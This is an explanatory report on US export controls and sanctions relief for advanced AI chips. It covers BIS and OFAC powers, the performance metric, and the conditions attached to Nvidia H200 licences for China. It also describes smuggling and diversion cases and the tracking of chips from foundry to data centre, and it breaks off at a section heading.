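# Monitoring chips, cloud computing and investment that reach AI developers under sanctions relief or export licences

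## What sanctions relief and export licences allow, and what has to be watched

Governments use sanctions and export controls to keep money, goods and technology from particular countries, companies or people. Since 2022, mainly to hold back China, the United States has applied such controls to the advanced chips that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need in large numbers to train and run their models. A government may still let a restricted developer buy chips, rent computing power or accept investment if everyone involved keeps to conditions on who may use the chips, how many may be supplied, where they must stay and when the permission ends. This is called conditional relief. It does little for the government that grants it unless someone can check whether the parties are keeping the conditions.

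Most of the rules are American, because US companies design the leading chips and the factories that make them use US technology. But officials often have to look in other countries, for example at a chip plant in Taiwan, a distributor in Singapore or a data centre in Malaysia.

### Two agencies

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, runs financial sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations.

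OFAC's restrictions mostly apply to persons and their property. The best known is blocking, which OFAC describes in its public guidance as a freeze. The owner keeps title to the money, shares or goods, but nobody may transfer or deal in them without permission. Whoever holds the frozen property must report it to OFAC within ten business days. All US citizens, permanent residents and companies must comply wherever they are, and a foreigner who causes an American to violate the rules also breaks them.

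BIS's controls follow the item. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a controlled chip stays controlled when its first buyer resells it. Export controls and sanctions can therefore treat the same company differently. A Chinese developer may be unable to buy an Nvidia chip but free to receive a dollar payment, and if one agency eases its restrictions, the other's stay in place.

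The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts buyers partly by name and partly by country. Its Entity List names foreign parties that may not receive specified US-controlled items without a licence. BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019 and, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, 140 more entities in December 2024 for their part in making advanced chips. But the list covers only the parties it names, and a buyer can set up a new company in days. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the US moved in October 2022 from controls on particular entities to controls on every advanced chip with certain characteristics. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened these controls a year later.

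Country Group D:5 is the set of countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts 24, among them China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Venezuela. Macau is outside the group, and BIS names it separately where it wants the same treatment. The group has legal effect only through other BIS rules that refer to it. Under the rules for advanced chips, applications to ship to a D:5 country usually face a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials start from a refusal. The same presumption covers a company anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in a D:5 country, so the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm is treated as a Chinese buyer.

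### Four forms of easing

A specific licence permits named parties to carry out a transaction or series of transactions that the law would otherwise forbid. Someone has to apply for it, and officials decide case by case, so they know from the start whom to check and what the applicant promised.

A general licence covers anyone who meets its terms. OFAC calls these licences "self-executing", meaning a company can read the terms, conclude that its transaction fits, and go ahead without asking. BIS licence exceptions work in much the same way. Both save a great deal of paperwork but make monitoring harder, since the agency may not know who is relying on the permission until it asks for records or something goes wrong.

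A waiver holds back the sanction itself but leaves it in law. Some laws that require the president to impose a sanction also let him waive it, typically for a limited time and after he reports to Congress on why the national interest calls for the waiver.

A suspension lifts a whole rule for a period. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. After a trade truce with Beijing, BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's daily journal of regulations. While a suspension runs, officials have no individual transactions to check against it. They monitor whether the deal behind it is holding and when the suspension is due to end.

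BIS can also ease a control by changing how it reviews licence applications. In January 2026 it moved Nvidia's H200 chip, for buyers in China and Macau, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which made licences easier to get but did not itself grant any.

### Why American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its leading chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A chip that never enters the United States still falls under US rules through the foreign direct product rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the test is whether the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or was made in a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip plants depend on American software and equipment, so in practice the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip.

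The foreign direct product rule has several versions. One covers foreign-made items when certain companies on the Entity List are party to the deal. The version for advanced computing adds tests of the chip's performance and its destination. When BIS first wrote this version in October 2022, only China and Macau met the destination test. The version now applies worldwide, and BIS kept it when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), a controlled chip remains under US rules after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a board or a server.

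According to the Federal Register (2022) notice that gathered these tests in one place, they determine only whether US regulations apply to an item. Whether the seller then needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the use.

### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a number that separates an ordinary processor from one that matters for AI. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

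TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Without it, a maker could quote a higher figure for the same chip by using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. Under the formula, a chip that handles 8-bit numbers exactly twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both.

The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 990 × 16 is about 15,800. This is consistent with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which lists the H200 as an example of a chip under the new ceiling of 21,000. It also fits the estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which put the H200 at almost ten times the control threshold before that rule, implying a threshold of about 1,600.

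TPP does not measure memory. The H200 and the older H100 have about the same TPP score because they use the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. But the H200 is better at running finished models because it has six stacks of fast memory, while the H100 has five of an earlier type. BIS therefore sets a second limit for the H200 class of 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor.

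Under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, applicants add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment or data centre. The threshold in BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 should be read the same way. The rule requires a licence when a data centre gives a Chinese company more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, which is about 760 H200s at 15,800 TPP each, or 95 eight-chip servers.

### Chips, rented computing power and money

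An AI developer can buy chips or use someone else's over a network, which export lawyers call remote access. Either way, it needs money from investors, lenders or customers. Governments can restrict chip purchases, remote access and funding. Each leaves records with different people, almost none of whom are officials.

| Flow | Who holds records | What the records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
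| Chips | Designer and foundry | Model, quantity, first buyer | Later owners |
| Chips | Server builder and distributor | Which servers went to which customer | The customer's own customers |
| Chips | Customs authorities | Declared goods, value, shipper and consignee | Whether the declaration is true |
| Chips | Data centre | Machines on site | How the machines got there |
| Rented computing power | Cloud provider or data-centre operator | Accounts, hours of use, payments | Who stands behind an account, and what they are computing |
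| Money | Bank | Payer, payee, amount | What the money bought |
| Money | Investor or lender | Stake, loan terms, rights over the company | Who funds the investor |

Each company that handles a chip knows whom it bought from and sold to, but little else about the chip's route. The Taiwanese trade daily DIGITIMES describes servers that leave the United States and pass through several intermediaries in Southeast Asia, mainly in Malaysia and Thailand, before they enter China. This is diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user, use or place that the licence or the law does not allow. To trace one such server, an investigator has to combine the records of perhaps five companies in four countries. According to DIGITIMES, Chinese regulations let the servers in once the importer has cleared customs and paid the taxes. Chinese customs may therefore have an accurate record of a server that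 arrived in breach of American law, but it has no duty to enforce that law.

Rented computing power looks easier to monitor than exported chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, points out that cloud providers meter their customers by the hour for billing and can cut off an account at once. No chip exporter has such control over a chip after delivery. But a provider may not know who its real customer is. Chinese customers have reportedly hidden behind intermediaries that rent in permissive jurisdictions, so that even exact usage data is recorded under the wrong company. Providers can guard against this with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller investigates who its customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. The firms that sold providers their hardware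 had little concern with the findings until recently, but since November 2026 BIS has expected exporters to obtain them.

Banks have long reported to OFAC, but a payment record shows only a sum and two names, and a wire transfer for "servers" looks the same whether or not the servers hold controlled chips. Lenders are in a better position because they can demand information before they lend. The law firm Katten advises clients who finance data centres to make export-control checks part of the decision to lend, and to write the loan so that a breach counts as a default, though this isn't evidence that lenders do so.

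### Why a licence takes more watching than a ban

Under a ban, a chip's presence in the banned country can be enough to show that it was smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese businessman shows off sanctions-busting Nvidia AI GPUs* reported on H200 servers in China and concluded that a working smuggling route existed. It needed no invoice or customs form to do so, because almost nobody in China could lawfully have received those servers.

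Even then, the inference holds only for chip models released after the controls were introduced. A chip that reached China before October 2022 may have been exported legally, and Nvidia built a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. The inference also depends on someone seeing the hardware, and Epoch AI's study of smuggling lists the undetected amount among its main uncertainties.

Once H200s can be exported to China under licence, finding one in a Chinese data centre does not by itself show a violation. Officials have to find out whether the chip came in under a licence, whether the licensed buyer still has it, who is using it remotely and for what, and whether total sales are still below the permitted number. To answer each question, they need an earlier record to compare with what they find.

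Licensed sales could make the presence of an H200 in China much weaker evidence of smuggling. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that the January 2026 rule would allow the sale of about 890,000 chips of this class to China. If buyers took all of them and smugglers brought in another 50,000 (an invented figure), about one in nineteen of these chips would be smuggled, compared with nearly all of them under the ban. This would happen only as licensed chips were delivered. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China. An H200 found there that day was therefore still about as likely to have been smuggled as one found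 a year before.

Tang and Tran describe the policy as a trade of "strict exclusion for managed access", in which continuing oversight of how the chips are used replaces a single decision at the border. They doubt that this oversight will work inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. IAPS concludes that nobody can feasibly control who ends up using the chips, so some of the benefit will reach military users whom the rules exclude.

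But licensing also gives investigators records to start from. Unlike smugglers, licensees have to give names, quantities and addresses in advance, and applicants for an H200 licence must list their remote users in restricted countries. Legal supply may also draw some buyers away from smugglers and from rented chips abroad. Tang and Tran think it plausible that demand for American cloud services would fall if H200s became easy to buy in China, since owning hardware can be cheaper and is less exposed to policy changes. They warn, however, that every further check gives Beijing another reason to push its companies towards Chinese chips, over which Washington has much less control.

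## The conditions written into a chip licence: Nvidia's H200 in China

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Five weeks later BIS turned the announcement into a rule. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters of the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, provided they certified certain facts about the chip, the American market and the Chinese buyer. Applications without those certifications, or a commitment to supply them before shipping, still face a presumption of denial.

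The rule covers any chip that was already on sale in the United States and falls below the ceilings on processing power and memory bandwidth. It removed an inconsistency in the terms first announced, which would have made the H200 legal to export while the older and weaker H100 stayed restricted. Reuters had noted the inconsistency in December, in a report that Business Day published as *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025).

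Nearly all the evidence comes from the exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certificates by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule sets no timetable and requires no inspection. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application, which is little time to assemble evidence about a Chinese data centre.

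The table lists the main conditions. BIS is the only checker named in the rule, so the last column shows who else could notice a breach.

| Condition | What the exporter supplies | Who holds the underlying records | Who else could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in the United States | A laboratory's certificate for each shipment | Laboratory | A second laboratory |
| Cap of 50% of US volume | Total US shipments since launch | Chip designer | Customs officials |
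| Sufficient US supply | Data on orders and lead times | Chip designer and foundry | American customers left waiting |
| Buyer's security and KYC checks | Descriptions of procedures and premises, and a list of remote users | Chinese buyer | Officials who visit the site |
| No military use | The exporter's confirmation | Chinese buyer and its customers | Intelligence agencies and journalists |

### The laboratory test and the detour through the United States

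Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and be free of control from China or any other country under a US arms embargo. Apart from its fee, it may have no financial interest in the deal. It measures the chip's TPP, its memory capacity and bandwidth, and the speed of its links to other chips. It may test a representative sample that it picks itself. The exporter sends the resulting certificate to BIS.

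The testing requirement is the easiest condition to verify, because the chips are in the United States and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have them tested again. But the test shows only whether the exporter has declared the right chip. In a press release, BIS described the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the specifications listed in the rule all concern performance. The rule also does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers, which would help an inspector match a chip in a Chinese data centre to a tested shipment.

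BIS may revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use the laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS they have chosen another laboratory.

The 25% payment is a separate measure, an import tariff under Section 232, a trade law that lets the president restrict imports on national-security grounds. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* lists the payment among the conditions of the BIS licensing rule, but the rule does not mention it. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

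The government had tried a more direct method in August 2025 by arranging to take a share of the revenue from licensed chip sales to China, including sales of Nvidia's weaker H20. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted that the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and that the law bars BIS from collecting fees for considering or issuing export licences. Thea Kendler, a former official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), called the legal authority "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

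A tariff is a tax on imports, so at least on its face it avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. But the government can collect it only if the chips enter the United States, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Under the arrangement described in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC's chips go to the United States for inspection, customs collects the duty, and the chips then leave for China. The licensing rule discourages shipping them directly from Taiwan to China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and that an application to ship the same chip to China from another country still faces a presumption of denial.

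The detour creates a physical checkpoint that a direct shipment from Taiwan would not have. Customs records the number and value of the chips that come in, the laboratory certifies them, and the exporter files an electronic declaration when they leave. Officials can compare these records with each other and with the licences. If Nvidia declared 100,000 chips on entry but its licences covered only 80,000 (invented figures), someone would have to explain the difference before the extra chips left the country. After export, officials must rely on the conditions that bind the buyer.

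### Counting chips against the American market

The second numerical limit caps exports to China and Macau at half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The binding text measures both sides in TPP, while the introduction to the rule refers to the amount of product shipped. For a single model, both measures give the same result, because every H200 has the same TPP. The count of US shipments runs from the day the product first reached American customers to the day of the licence application, so the cap rises as long as American sales continue.

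IAPS cited an estimate of 890,000 permitted chips, which implies American shipments of about 1.8 million. Nvidia and AMD know their own figures exactly, and BIS can compare them with customs data and company accounts. Because the cap refers to chips exported, BIS also has to keep a running total of chips it has licensed but the companies have not yet shipped.

The weak point is the phrase "for end use in the United States". If an American buyer told its supplier that it would use a server in the United States, but the server later reached China through Southeast Asia, its chips would still count as American sales and would raise the legal quota for China by half their number.

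The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer, allowing for normal lead times, and will not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Customers can tell when their orders are late, but not why. The promise about foundry capacity is harder to check, because an official would have to work out what TSMC would otherwise have made.

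In December 2025, before BIS published the rule, Nvidia told Chinese clients that it planned to add production capacity for the H200 and would take orders for that capacity from the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The new capacity may not have come at the expense of American buyers, but only Nvidia and TSMC have the records to show whether it did.

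The only penalty the rule itself sets for a false certificate is a return to a presumption of denial. For anything more, BIS has to use its general powers. These allow it to bring administrative cases or refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, as CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* explains. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned exporters about this "certification risk" in the title of its briefing, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The threat of enforcement does much more to deter Nvidia and AMD, American companies with a great deal to lose, than to deter a buyer in China.

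### What the Chinese buyer has to promise

The exporter depends on the buyer to meet the remaining conditions. The buyer must describe its physical security and KYC procedures, and list the remote users it intends to serve who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The exporter passes this information to BIS.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify some further promises. Neither military users nor companies on the Entity List may have access to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) to anyone not already named in the licence.

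A description of KYC procedures is poor evidence that the buyer follows them. The account records and usage logs that would show this stay in China, where American officials cannot inspect them unless Beijing allows an end-use check. The list of remote users is more useful, because officials can compare it with their own blacklists before they approve a licence, and with whatever they discover later. But it covers only the users the buyer intended to serve at the time of the application, and the rule sets no date for an update, although a cloud company may take on new customers every day.

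The term on model weights is unusual because a company could break it publicly. A cloud provider that trained a model on licensed H200s and then published the weights would appear to have transferred them to people the licence does not name. BIS would still have to show which chips the company had used for training, and the buyer holds those records too.

To comply with the ban on military use, the exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also confirms that no company on the Entity List is party to the deal. The export regulations define all these terms. The rule does not refer to the 1260H list, the Pentagon's separate register of companies it links to the Chinese military.

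The House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records on 19 November 2026. Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that BIS had allowed the internet company Tencent to buy 150,000 chips, although Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025. BIS also approved sales to Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon had added those three to its list in February 2026, soon withdrew that version, and named them again in June, after BIS had approved the sales. The four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total.

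Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review. Commerce replied that the January rule added significant national-security requirements. Both can be right, since an approval for Tencent may satisfy the wording of the rule and still give chips to a company the Pentagon distrusts. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that two companies named in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smugglers. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) relays a New York Times report of empty offices at their addresses and ownership ties to sanctioned firms.

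Users excluded by the rule want the chips. A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, reported in Business Day, found that elite universities and bodies affiliated with the Chinese military had tried to buy H200s on the grey market before the policy changed. Reuters later reported, in an article carried by Khaleej Times as *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), that a university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026, although it was on a US export blacklist. The article does not establish whether the chips came from a licensed buyer or a smuggler. If a licensed buyer resold them, BIS could refuse it further licences and put it on the Entity List, but neither step would recover the chips.

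### How officials and companies settled the terms

The January rule sets out what an applicant must submit. Each licence also carries its own conditions, which are normally confidential, and Nvidia had a part in drafting them. Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, described the process to members of Congress in private in December 2026. According to the House committee's summary of his testimony, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave him the proposed conditions early in the year. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, which suggested edits, and Teter presented their views on a call with US agencies. Khaleej Times reported that it was unclear whether Commerce had accepted any of the changes.

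Semafor reported, as relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), that Teter held a call in January with more than a dozen officials working on the terms. He mentioned a meeting with President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and told them: "He wants this to go fast." The officials wanted sellers to know who their cloud customers were before shipping, which Teter called a deal-killer. They also wanted sellers to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips, while Nvidia pressed for a threshold in the tens of thousands. A buyer with a quota of 4,000 chips, the size of BYD's, would probably be vetted under the officials' threshold but certainly not under Nvidia's.

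Semafor's sources had access to a detailed account of the call. BIS did not directly address the pressure in its reply. It said that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with the companies concerned and often revise them when a company raises a reasonable business objection, and that four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) approve the final versions. After Teter's testimony, Commerce called the result "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions". Since the conditions remain confidential, outsiders cannot compare the final text with the draft. Consultation can make a condition more workable, but here the companies that officials meant to monitor, including the Chinese buyers, were commenting on how that would be done.

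Enforcement is also in doubt. Four people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm told CBS News that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025, and some of them blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations against him "completely false". The cases began before any H200 licence existed, but the same office would have to pursue any breach of those licences.

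### Many approvals, few deliveries

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 21 applications for 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million or more that Nvidia and AMD had asked for. The total is close to the 890,000 that IAPS cited as the number the rule allows. BIS may have been approving chips up to the cap, or the match may be a coincidence. The cap applies to each product separately, and according to Business Today the committee's document did not specify which models the approved companies had applied for.

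Officials granted Tencent, Baidu and BYD everything they had requested, but gave Alibaba only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. In August the Financial Times had put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Tencent's 150,000, which includes its subsidiaries, exceeds that figure, and the licensing records are the better evidence.

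Deliveries were slow to start. Nvidia had hoped to send 40,000 to 80,000 chips from stock by mid-February, but by late February it had sold none. In May Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance but were still waiting for deliveries. On 14 July Kessler told the House committee that there had been "very few shipments against licenses", according to the South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. Further approvals, including one for a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, became public the same week, according to Forkast News. In August the Financial Times reported the first sizeable deliveries, of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent.

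By then the main obstacle was approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, which has to approve every purchase individually. Chinese regulators began in December 2025 by asking companies how many H200s they wanted and for what purpose, and considered making them buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each order. In July 2026, according to The Information, officials told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, with total approvals possibly below 200,000, and that they should favour Chinese processors for running models. Officials also wanted buyers to keep most of the H200s that the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland, and directed them to Hong Kong.

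As a result, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Chinese officials therefore hold a second set of records on who may buy the chips and how many, but they compiled them to protect Chinese chipmakers and have little reason to share them with Washington.

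The January rule does not directly address how to monitor the chips stored in Hong Kong. It requires a description of security at the final buyer's premises, but these chips had passed the American checkpoint and not yet reached their destination. When Kessler said "very few" in July, he was referring to Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Unless he excluded stored chips, most of the 600,000 must have arrived in less than four months.

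Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of the 600,000 chips to customers. It reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October from licensed products of its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That would be only $4,000 per chip if all 600,000 had been sold. A year earlier, a grey-market server with eight H200s cost about $300,000, or nearly $40,000 per chip with the rest of the machine included. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 130,000 chips. Customs records offer another test, because the United States should have collected duty on every chip that took the prescribed route, whether or not it had been sold.

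Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips. Five days later his interim successor, Colette Kress, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That day Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Business Today reported that the halt included shipments Washington had already approved.

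The government did not withdraw the policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he "wouldn't anticipate any change", International Business Times reported in *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Chips already in the hands of Chinese buyers remain under US control, so somebody still has to check where they are and who uses them.

### The arguments against the record

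Kessler defended the rule by arguing that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had warned that if Huawei's AI chips were everywhere in five years, America would have lost, and the administration reasoned that selling American chips legally would weaken China's incentive to build its own. In Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea of keeping China dependent this way "a delusion" because Beijing would promote its own industry whatever Washington sold.

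Events have so far supported Baker. Chinese companies wanted far more American chips than BIS would license, and their own government limited their purchases. But so few chips were delivered that nobody knows whether large sales would have slowed Huawei. There were also too few licensed chips to test the hope that legal supply would undercut smugglers. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier.

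The record on control is mixed. BIS limited the quantity of chips, cutting the companies' requests by about three-quarters and Alibaba's by more than nine-tenths, which supports Nvidia's description of the process as strict and the volumes as limited. But the licensing records and the companies' statements deal with approvals and sales, and offer no evidence of how well the buyers' KYC checks worked. IAPS had doubted that anybody could control who finally used the chips, and neither Commerce nor Nvidia has published anything that answers that doubt.

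Critics also objected to the volume. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said the decision put America's "competitive edge up for sale". The approvals support this concern, since nearly 880,000 H200-class chips would greatly increase China's computing power. Deliveries do not support it yet, mainly because of Beijing's import limits and then Nvidia's own halt. Neither is an American licence condition, and either could end without a change in the rule. BIS would then have to monitor several hundred thousand chips for as long as the licences last.

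Some members of Congress supported the rule on the understanding that BIS would enforce it. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, told a hearing in January that rules "are only as good as your willingness to enforce them", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Commerce gave Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. The public learned the quantities only six months after the approvals, when Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block a specific licence by joint resolution. Mast's committee passed it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and senators later added it to a draft defence bill.

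## Following chips after they leave the factory

American laboratories test H200s bound for China, but most of Nvidia's chips go elsewhere. These include newer models that data centres in other countries are allowed to buy but that BIS has not licensed for China. To find out whether one of these chips has stayed where it should, an official has to follow it from the foundry to a packaging plant, a server builder, usually a distributor, and finally a rack in a data centre.

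### What the foundry knows

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. TSMC, the largest, knows who ordered a chip, which manufacturing process it used and how many it delivered, but it may know much less about what the chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) noted, in a rule written to deal with this problem, that a contract may stop a foundry from analysing its customer's design file, and that performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway. Foundries therefore depended heavily on the designer to declare whether a chip exceeded the control threshold.

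In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor sold by Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, and by that spring TSMC faced a possible $1 billion fine, according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs*. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. If that is even roughly right, TSMC's own checks failed on a very large scale, and it took a private company to uncover the failure.

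From October 2023, BIS required foundries to ask further questions about any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export-control threshold. Another company could also package a modest chip into a more powerful product after it had left the foundry.

Since a January 2025 rule, BIS has presumed that any logic chip made on an advanced process is restricted, whatever its designer calls it. A foundry or packaging company needs a licence to ship such a chip anywhere in the world unless it can overcome that presumption. The 2025 text allowed three ways to do so. The designer could be on BIS's list of approved companies, which began with 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. The designer could instead qualify as "authorised", a status for companies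 from Taiwan or certain mostly allied countries that have no parent in an arms-embargoed country and agree to hand over information about themselves. Or one of 24 approved packaging companies could vouch for the number of transistors in the finished product. BIS preferred these tests because the companies can check the facts themselves, such as which process a foundry used.

Authorised designers are monitored most closely. The foundry fills in a vetting form on each one, recording whether the company is genuine, whether it appears on a US blacklist, and whether anything about the order looks odd, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. The foundry sends BIS the form every quarter with the names and quantities of the chips it has sold. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due on 31 May, so BIS might not have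 learned of a delivery in early February until almost four months later, when it could stop the customer's next order but not the first.

BIS tightened the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced the remote-access controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised, and the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised because Israel is outside the eligible country groups, so those without approved status faced immediate disruption. Sorting designers by country is quick, but it also burdens companies that nobody has accused of anything.

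Officials need to know where Nvidia's chips go after they leave the factory, but the foundry rule does little to help with this. Nvidia was on the rule's approved list from the start, and its chips' capabilities are already known.

### From the packaging plant to the rack

Nvidia's data-centre chips and the servers that contain them carry serial numbers, so an inspector who finds a machine can ask Nvidia or the server builder who first bought it. The chips may have changed hands several times since then, and no one has to report those transfers to a government register. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes combining a central chip registry with checks on where the chips are.

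When a server leaves the United States, the exporter files an electronic declaration with the value of the goods, their export classification, the buyer abroad and any licence. The declaration does not list every chip's serial number. If a factory in Taiwan ships a server straight to Malaysia, normally no one files an American declaration, even though the chips remain under American rules. American officials then need customs data from Taiwan and Malaysia, whose governments decide whether to share it.

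BIS closed part of this gap in November 2026, when it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates. Applicants have to name the parties to BIS before the chips move. Buyers with an American parent are exempt in the first five countries, but exporters must report those sales. A server that reached Malaysia lawfully in 2025 may have no licence file, and BIS would have to reconstruct its history from company records.

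Distributors hold the next set of records, including invoices, delivery notes and payment records. Export rules require the companies involved to keep these for five years and produce them when BIS asks. But the records can be false, so checking a declared address requires a visit. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

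### Visiting the buyer

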